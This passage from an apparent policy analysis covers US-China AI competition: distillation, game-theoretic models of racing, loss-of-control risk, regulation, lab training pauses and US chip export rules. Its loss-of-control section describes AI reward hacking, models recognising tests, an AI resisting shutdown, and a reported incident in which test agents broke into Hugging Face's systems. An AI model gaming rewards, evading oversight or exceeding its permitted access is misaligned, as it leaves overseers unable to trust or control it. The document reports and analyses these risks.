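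The best evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. In July, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) was pessimistic about stopping it. But by late November better safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and had slowed Moonshot, according to people who spoke anonymously to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. New American chip limits arrived the same month, so it is hard to separate the two causes. Still, companies that didn't depend on distillation would have had little reason to slow down when it got harder.

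Moonshot's response also shows why copying is hard to stop. One of these people said the company has begun to distill models from Google and Meta instead. Guarding models protects the American lead only if every American company guards its best ones, and a company that sells access to millions of customers can't easily tell which customers are using its models to train a rival's.

Distillation can keep a follower close behind a leader, but it is a poor way to overtake one, which matters for the three-step argument. It can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it depends on someone else having built that model first. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

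### Lithography and stealth aircraft

Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft. The US Air Force put its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, into service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, did not enter service until 2017. China knew for most of those years that stealth worked, but that knowledge helped it far less than the release of o1 helped DeepSeek.

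Arbel and Tokson explain the difference by what each lead depends on. Lithography machines such as ASML's and stealth technology require factories, enormous investment and skills that engineers learn on the job and can't fully write down. AI methods spread through research papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers, so a rival can copy an algorithm after reading a few pages.

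AI resembles both cases, because a frontier developer needs methods that spread quickly and chips that don't. The American lead in methods looks short, but the lead in compute looks more durable because it depends on the same lithography machines that Arbel and Tokson use as a counterexample. They argue that o1 weakened this advantage by moving the contest from compute to algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. But reasoning models generate many more words for each answer, so they need more compute to run. Arbel and Tokson accept that chip design, lithography, data centers and electricity may provide a lasting lead.

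Even a lasting lead may not be decisive. The United States kept its advantage in stealth for more than 30 years, and China grew into its main rival during that time.

### Could self-improvement outrun copying?

Supporters of the three-step argument can reply that all of this history comes from a time when people did the research. If AI did the research instead, progress might speed up so much that copying could no longer keep pace. Arbel and Tokson say that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might be one reason to expect a lasting lead, but they doubt that it would be enough to secure one.

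They point out that returns in technology usually diminish. According to the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly similar improvement, so a developer that went from 1,000 to 10,000 chips for one such improvement would need 100,000 for the next. They also expect hardware, factories and electricity to become the bottleneck, because even a brilliant AI researcher has to run experiments on real machines. That could favor China, which according to Graylin builds more new power capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. At present, though, China is shorter of advanced chips than of electricity.

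The scaling laws are weaker evidence than they seem because they describe what happens when developers add compute to a known method, while an AI researcher would also look for better methods that get more out of the same chips. Rivals might also not catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves, although Arbel and Tokson expect them to. Suppose self-improvement doubled each side's capability every three months and China started six months after the United States. The American system would stay two doublings ahead, or four times as capable, unless China found a way to improve faster.

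There is evidence from 2026 that AI already does some of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers during training, and Alibaba used it for research on training methods and model architecture. This supports the first step of the argument but weakens the second, because Chinese rivals were using the leader's AI to speed up their own research. An American company could prevent this by keeping its best model for its own researchers, but it would lose the income from selling it.

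The gap is some evidence against runaway self-improvement. If American companies' research were already compounding faster than Chinese developers could copy it, the American lead should be growing quickly, but estimates from 2026 are close to Epoch AI's earlier average. Ahmed reported in November that the gap might widen, but safeguards against distillation and the new chip limits could explain a wider gap even if American research hasn't sped up. American companies could still have a larger lead in models they haven't released.

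### Turning a lead into dominance

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that the space race had a clear end when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, while AI has no finish line. A country that gets a better military AI system this year will face a better rival system later. They write that the only way to win for good would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted.

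This is a good answer to the slogan, but the three-step argument needs only a point after which the rival can't catch up, not a finish line. The more serious problem is that the leader would have to act to keep its rival from catching up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, as Graylin notes, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A government with a temporary lead in AI would also have to decide whether to stop its rival, and a rival that expected it to try might attack first.

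China would also still have its nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could disable them, because many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that an attacker could reach. A decisive advantage is still possible, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. But the leading country would have to be almost certain of success before attacking, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several of its cities.

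Armed forces are also slow to adopt new models. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can take over 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work, and that planners of the Iran operation reportedly used a 20-month-old version of Claude. If so, the delay between building a model and using it in war was about three times as long as the American lead over China. A government that believed it had superintelligence would probably move faster, but it would then be relying on a barely tested system for its defense.

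Economic dominance seems even harder to keep. Each new user of a social media service makes it more useful to everyone else, which helps the company keep its lead. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has few of these network effects. Customers can switch to another model if it is better or cheaper. Graylin says the most popular model among Cursor's users changed nearly every month in 2025. A Google engineer made a similar argument in an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", using "moat" to mean a lasting defense against competitors.

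Cheaper competitors also put pressure on the leader. According to Fortune, Fable costs $50 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes), while Kimi K3 costs $15 and DeepSeek V4 costs $0.87. If the models were interchangeable, nobody would pay almost 60 times as much for Fable as for DeepSeek V4. The leading American developers still earn far more than their Chinese rivals, so many customers evidently think a lead of several months is worth paying for. However, they can stop paying as soon as that lead disappears.

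Graylin describes the commercial contest as a "platform race", in which a country gains influence by getting others to build on its technology. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 modified versions. A company that has built its products around Qwen may not want to rebuild them when a slightly better American model comes out. This kind of advantage could outlast a lead in model capability, and it wouldn't necessarily go to the country that reached AGI first.

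A short lead can still have military value. Graylin, who wants narrower export controls, accepts that in a direct conflict some controls might provide time to strengthen defenses and coordinate with allies. If a country had a powerful hacking model six months before its rival, it could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own power grid, banks and weapons. Many of those repairs would still protect it after the rival caught up.

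## When does competition leave both sides worse off?

Even a short lead in AI can have military value, so each government has a reason to pursue one. Whether the pursuit leaves both worse off depends on how much the winner gains, how much the loser suffers, and how likely the competition is to end in a disaster for both. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how these factors interact.

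### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In this thought experiment, police question two partners in crime separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both betray, both get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

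*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, sums up a common argument that the United States has no choice but to race: if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. The post quotes one advocate of racing who writes that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button".

The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the others goes for the stag, and a hunter who distrusts them settles for a rabbit. Distrust is the only reason to cheat in a stag hunt, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma wants to cheat even on a partner who is sure to cooperate.

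AI competition could be either game, depending on how dangerous it is. Suppose each country can race or hold back, and its position today counts as zero. If both hold back, each gets 5. If either races, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −4. A country that races alone wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. Racing also has a chance, q, of ending in an AI disaster in which each country loses 50. This chance is the same whether one or both race.

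A country that races alone gets 10 if there is no disaster and −50 if there is one, so its average payoff is 10(1 − q) − 50q, or 10 − 60q. If both race, each averages 3 without a disaster, halfway between 10 and −4, so its average payoff is 3(1 − q) − 50q, or 3 − 53q. A country that holds back while the other races averages −4(1 − q) − 50q, or −4 − 46q.

**Illustration: average payoff to one country, using invented numbers**

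| What the countries do | Payoff | q = 0 | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 10 − 60q | 10 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| Both race | 3 − 53q | 3 | 0.35 | −2.3 | −7.6 |
| This country holds back while the other races | −4 − 46q | −4 | −6.3 | −8.6 | −13.2 |

With no risk of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 10 rather than 5) or races (3 rather than −4). Both therefore race and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back.

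Mutual restraint becomes stable once the payoff from racing alone falls below 5, the payoff from mutual restraint. That happens when q is above 1/12, or about 8.3 percent, which makes the game a stag hunt. Neither country gains by racing if the other holds back, but each would still race if it expected the other to, because the payoff from racing (3 − 53q) is then higher than the payoff from restraint (−4 − 46q) for any q below 1.

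If both countries race, both would be worse off than they are today once q passes 3/53, or about 5.7 percent. They are in the worst position when q is between 5.7 and 8.3 percent, because each still has a reason to start a race despite that loss.

Racing together is worse than restraint at every level of risk in the table, but this depends on the size of the prize. If winning were worth 20, two racers would get an average of 8 each at zero risk, which is more than they would get from restraint. Racing would then leave both worse off only when q passed about 5.2 percent. People who expect the winner to gain lasting dominance therefore have a reason to accept more risk than people who expect a lead of a few months.

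### When two racers are more dangerous than one

Babic and Wong (2026), of the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI competition is a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each is better off acting alone if the other won't cooperate. In their account, rivals race for something that only one of them can have and that neither can stop the other from using. AI models are the reverse, because many people can use the same model at once and OpenAI can shut out Chinese users. The "stag" is the joint gain from trading in AI and from avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one country overestimates the threat from the other.

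A shared technology doesn't guarantee a stag hunt. Two armies can use the same kind of AI, but only one can have the better version, and a government may care most about having it. The competition is a stag hunt only if each country would rather hold back than race when it knows that its rival is holding back. Babic and Wong don't assign payoffs, so they leave open whether this condition holds.

Their example of a true race is the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive toward a cliff and the first to back out loses. Game theorists call this chicken. AI competition takes this form if two racers are much more dangerous than one, perhaps because each cuts safety work to keep up with the other. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 7, more than holding back too. But if the rival is certain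 to race, holding back is worth −6.3 and racing is worth −7.6, so it is better to hold back. Each government would then gain by convincing the other that it would never stop, which is dangerous if both try it.

Researchers at RAND have used more than one of these games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a race model to include dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. That fits the table, where raising q turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

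### Racing to the Precipice

The table treats the chance of disaster as fixed, but developers can choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that choice. It has four variables:

- **Teams (n):** the number of developers trying to build the first powerful AI.
- **Capability (c):** each team's skill, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
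- **Safety (s):** how careful each team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity (e):** how much each team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of safety, s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, so e measures how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters relative to safety. A weak team can overtake a strong one just by cutting safety if µ is small, but skill usually decides the race if µ is large.

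Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When every team knows everyone's capability, the best team wins and sets its safety at its lead over the second-best team divided by the enmity, e. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.3. Accepting defeat gives it 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the follower could get a better payoff by overtaking than by accepting defeat.

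The other two cases have different equilibria. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a limit of 1. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(en − e + 1), with the same limit, so weaker teams take more risks. With µ set to 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
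|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the danger. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. The danger also falls when skill matters more. For two teams with an enmity of 1, raising the importance of skill (µ) from 1 to 2 cuts the three risks to 0, 33 and 42 percent.

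Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how strong they are or how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is weak, or only slightly behind, has a reason to take risks that an uninformed team doesn't have. American and Chinese developers can compare their released models on public tests, so their situation is closer to the last column than the first.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for real countries. The model also has only one round, so no team can slow down for a month to see whether its rival does the same. But even mild rivalry is dangerous in the model. The payoffs in the first table correspond to an enmity of only about 0.23, since −4 is much closer to 10 than to −50. At that level, with two teams, µ at 1 and full information, the chance of disaster is 22 percent.

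In the model, the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows and as enmity falls, so supporters of a larger American lead and supporters of cooperation can both cite it. But a policy that increased the lead at the expense of reducing enmity, or the reverse, could make the leader less careful. If chip restrictions raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

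### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premises of people who want to race and argue that racing is still a mistake. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, an American project would face three dangers.

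A rival that expected to lose the race to superintelligence might attack before the United States finished its project. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, and none helps the case for racing. The rival might not know what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide its project, but the necessary data centers would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

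Losing control of the system would also be unusually likely and unusually harmful. An AI that could defeat every other military could defeat that of the country that built it. It would have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead of rival systems, leaving researchers little time to learn how to control it.

Even an AI system under full human control could end American democracy. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Americans who support racing to protect democracy should take this risk seriously.

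Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a rational government might still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it waits, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which Washington considers as bad as losing control. Building is therefore the smaller risk. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent would make waiting the smaller risk.

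They conclude that the countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and that checks on an agreement don't have to be perfect. According to the first table, if the risk of disaster is 10 percent, a country should hold back only if it is at least 86 percent sure that the other is doing so. If the risk is 20 percent, being 44 percent sure is enough. More dangerous technology therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, provided that both governments know how dangerous it is.

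This condition is the weak point in the argument. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 15 percent and Beijing puts it at 2 percent. Beijing expects 8.8 from racing alone and 5 from restraint, so it races. Washington then races too, even though it expects to end up worse off than today, because holding back would be even worse. A government that expected superintelligence to be powerful but not dangerous could push a more worried one into racing.

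The argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could try to lead in chips, industrial AI or ordinary military software without pursuing superintelligence.

### Losing control as a shared loss

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues, gives a similar list of three dangers without assuming that governments are rational or that the winner would dominate. The United States could lose the race. The race could also lead to war, because it would rush decisions in a crisis and make each side less sure of the other's strength. Finally, humanity could lose control of AI. War and loss of control threaten both countries, while losing the race would hurt only one.

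Loss of control could begin with an ordinary training problem. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for good results, but the reward only approximates what they want, and a capable system may find an unintended way to earn it. Developers also can't infer a system's goals from its behavior alone, since two systems with different goals can behave identically during training and differently afterward. Testing may not expose the difference, because today's best models can often recognize a test. A system far more capable than people might do great harm without being hostile, simply by taking resources that people need, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from turning it off.

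A race makes this more likely because building a powerful system is faster than building a safe one. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for researchers in the two countries to work together on safety. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If they decide independently, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will go ahead.

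Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who fear falling behind may accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control. The first table shows why, since even at a 10 percent risk, a country that expects its rival to race still prefers racing (−2.3) to holding back (−8.6).

Nobody knows how likely this kind of disaster is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 percent of those who answered the question thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043, though such an AI might not be superintelligent. The political scientist James Fearon is more skeptical and asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that people can't yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't show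 that q is above 1/12.

The evidence is better that AI systems can break rules while pursuing a goal. In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organization METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI moved to contain them once it learned what had happened, so this was not a permanent loss of control.

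The incident also shows that a loss of control doesn't have to harm both countries equally. A smaller accident might hurt only the country where it happened, and a rival might even welcome it. The table's equal loss of 50 fits a system that people can't contain anywhere. Neither government benefits if the other fails to prevent that kind of disaster, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control.

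### Would a cautious leader be safer than a reckless one?

The best reply to these arguments is that somebody may build superintelligence anyway, and it matters who builds it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up part of that lead to get safety right. He expected Washington to use its position of strength to set up an international safety regime.

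The payoffs support part of this. Suppose a Chinese project carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, an American one carries 5 percent, and China is certain to race. If the United States holds back, its average payoff is −13.2. If it joins and wins half the time, the average rises to −3.1. Even if racing raised the American risk to 20 percent, joining would still be better, at −7.6. The United States therefore has a good reason to compete with a reckless rival that won't stop. But all three payoffs are far below 5, so they are a poor reason to start a race with a rival that might hold back.

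Rendall and colleagues question whether Aschenbrenner's plan could work. China would have to stay peaceful while it falls behind, then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without inflicting more harm than Washington could bear. The American government would also have to use its lead for safety, and they argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A lead of only six or seven months is also of limited use for safety, because a developer can use that time only once.

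It isn't clear which country would be more careful. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, including security assessments, while Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. But many of the Chinese rules concern political content, and a model that avoids forbidden topics can still be hard to control.

Another reply is that researchers need to work with the most capable models to make them safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, answers that researchers already have access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still don't know how to fix these problems. He adds that rules don't have to stop research. After biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, they paused some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and agreed on levels of containment that let the work continue. Agreeing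 was easier for them, though, because they weren't competing for military dominance.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable, while Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition invites disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite Kreps, among others, for the idea that AGI might be less prone to the emotions and errors that lead governments to misjudge each other. That benefit would come only after both countries had reached AGI safely, so it doesn't make the race itself less dangerous.

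Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* that the United States should focus on surviving the transition to AGI, however fast it happens. They want a more resilient AI industry and better defenses against hostile military AI. These measures would help even if no agreement were possible, but they might also make racing more attractive. If better defenses halved the harm from a disaster from 50 to 25, both countries would be better off at any given risk, but each would be tempted to race alone until the risk reached 14 percent instead of 8.

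### Does talk of a race weaken regulation?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a political version of the same trap. Each government relaxes its rules because it fears the other will get ahead, and both end up with more dangerous AI. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". It depends on three beliefs: that moving faster for a short time brings a lasting lead, that safety rules cause serious delay, and that being first makes a country more secure than keeping the rules would have.

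In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose to China without it. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI argued that state rules could undermine national security. Senator Ted Cruz said the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules.

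Something similar may have happened in China, though the evidence is less direct because officials there make decisions in private. The final version of the 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a requirement that every service get a license in advance. Abiri connects this to Beijing's wish to keep its developers competitive. The government gave up less than this change may suggest, because the rules kept their controls on political content.

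Rivalry has weakened international commitments too. The United States, China and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British-hosted summit in 2023. Abiri reads the declaration as binding them only to meet again.

Like the earlier lobbying, these examples show that people use the race argument, but not how well it works. The ban on state rules never became law, and companies would probably oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry.

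Abiri is less convincing when he argues that well-designed rules cause little delay. He points out that the US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave it fixed deadlines and more money. But a 9.9-month review of each new AI model would last longer than the American lead. He also reports that a security assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months, about as long as the gap between the two countries' best models.

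Safety rules differ greatly in how much they slow AI development. Requiring government approval for every model could cause months of delay. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would cause much less, and requiring them to protect their models' parameters from theft could help preserve the American lead. Someone who thinks every month matters can still support the last two requirements.

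### What happened when American companies paused

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

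The race argument continued during the same months. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in favor of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. In September, Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by insisting that whoever wins AI wins.

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, no developer would pause voluntarily, because its rivals would gain. These companies paused without any promise from China. One explanation is that the incidents raised their estimate of the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more information about rivals' capabilities makes a race riskier, but in the first table, more information about the danger can make it safer by pushing q above 1/12. The companies also faced costs that the table leaves out, such as lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, which fall mainly on the developer that causes the accident.

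The first pause also carried little risk that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI, because two weeks is about 7 percent of a lead of six and a half months. This fits both Aschenbrenner's claim that a leader can use part of its lead for safety and Armstrong and colleagues' result that a larger lead makes the leader more careful. But OpenAI's closest rivals are American, and two weeks is a much larger part of its lead over them. Its decision to pause anyway counts against the idea that competition always forces developers to keep going.

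All of these pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they are better evidence that developers respond to accidents than that developers prevent them. Responding afterward may be enough for an accident like the one at Hugging Face, but with a system that people couldn't contain, developers would have to stop before they had seen it fail.

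## What do the American chip limits forbid?

OpenAI's lead over Chinese developers depends partly on the Chinese developers' shortage of advanced chips, which the US government has worked to maintain since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revised the chip limits every year since then. They cover AI chips, the memory and machines needed to make them, and, since November 2026, renting chips in other countries.

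### How a control works

BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology that companies may need permission to export. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090 if they reach certain performance thresholds, whoever makes them, and servers that contain these chips fall under 4A090. The seller has to find out where the chip is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for, because these facts determine whether the export needs a license. If it does, the seller applies to BIS, which decides according to a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless it sees a strong reason to agree. Under "case-by-case review", it considers each application without presuming an outcome.

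A license requirement is therefore a ban only as long as the government refuses licenses. It can loosen the limits without taking anything off the list, as it did in 2026.

The chip rules apply to Macau and to a group of countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a license to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, so that suppliers need a license to sell it goods that other customers can buy freely.

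Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. The United States extends its law to them through "foreign direct product" rules. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that these rules can cover a foreign-made product with no American parts if it is the direct product of American software or technology, or of a factory that depends on American equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC makes the chip with American machines, so it needs an American license to send the finished chip to China.

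### How BIS measures a chip

The current thresholds date from October 2023 and use two formulas:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length
- **Performance density** = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. Engineers count it as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip handles short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the speeds comparable. If the results differ by bit length, the highest one counts. The area includes only silicon made with modern processes, roughly 16 nanometers or finer.

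Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Its area is 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. It has the same area but can do only 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 148 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368 and its performance density is 2.9.

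| Test for a data center chip | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| **License required:** TPP of 4,800 or more | Over the limit | Under the limit |
| **License required:** TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Over the limit | Density too low |
| **Advance notice required:** TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Already needs a license | TPP too low by 32 |
| **Advance notice required:** TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Already needs a license | Density too low by 0.3 |

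The H20 is under all four limits, two of them by a small margin. For chips in the notice categories, the seller has to notify BIS before exporting them to China, and BIS can then require a license.

The density test stops companies from splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800. But each piece would still have a density of 19.4, so it would need a license. Nvidia would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get the TPP of each one below 1,600.

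Neither formula includes memory. The H20 does arithmetic at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, but its memory delivers data about 20 percent faster. When a finished model writes a long answer, fetching data from memory often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 is therefore good for running a frontier model, though poor for training one.

### From the first rule to a worldwide one

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they restricted exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". They also stopped Americans from supporting Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips, even if the work involved no American goods, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing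 Business With China*.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was powerful and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly when they train a large model, so a slow link delays all of them. But Nvidia could comply by slowing only the link. It sold China the H800, which did 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100.

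On 17 October 2023 BIS closed this gap by replacing the link test with performance density. It also extended the license requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. The controls now also covered equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometers. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the equipment change as an apparent attempt to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

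The next big package, on 2 December 2024, targeted China's own chip industry. BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List, most of them Chinese, and restricted some high-bandwidth memory. It also extended its controls over foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for 16 of the listed entities. In its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024), BIS said the aim was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

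In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies would have had no limit on the number of chips they could get. China and other countries under an arms embargo would have faced a presumption of denial. Every other country would have had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, which it could have doubled by making security commitments to the US government.

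American companies and several allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was under every threshold. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a company directly. In July the administration reversed the decision and said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China.

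President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is more than three times the main limit, but its memory is larger and faster.

The H200 is still on the list, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of this class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to American customers, so a company that sold 1 million H200s in the United States could send at most 500,000. The seller also has to show that the exports won't delay American orders, and the Chinese buyer has to keep unauthorized parties from using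 the chips remotely.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

The fee is hard to reconcile with the security argument, because paying 25 percent to the US Treasury doesn't make an H200 less useful to a Chinese weapons designer. It fits better with David Sacks's goal of having the world run on American technology. Supporters of that goal can argue that a Chinese developer who buys from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei.

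### Renting chips in other countries

These rules limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, but the companies could still rent access to chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's top importers of advanced AI chips as sales to China fell. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but many stayed in local data centers that served Chinese customers remotely, and this remote service appeared to be legal.

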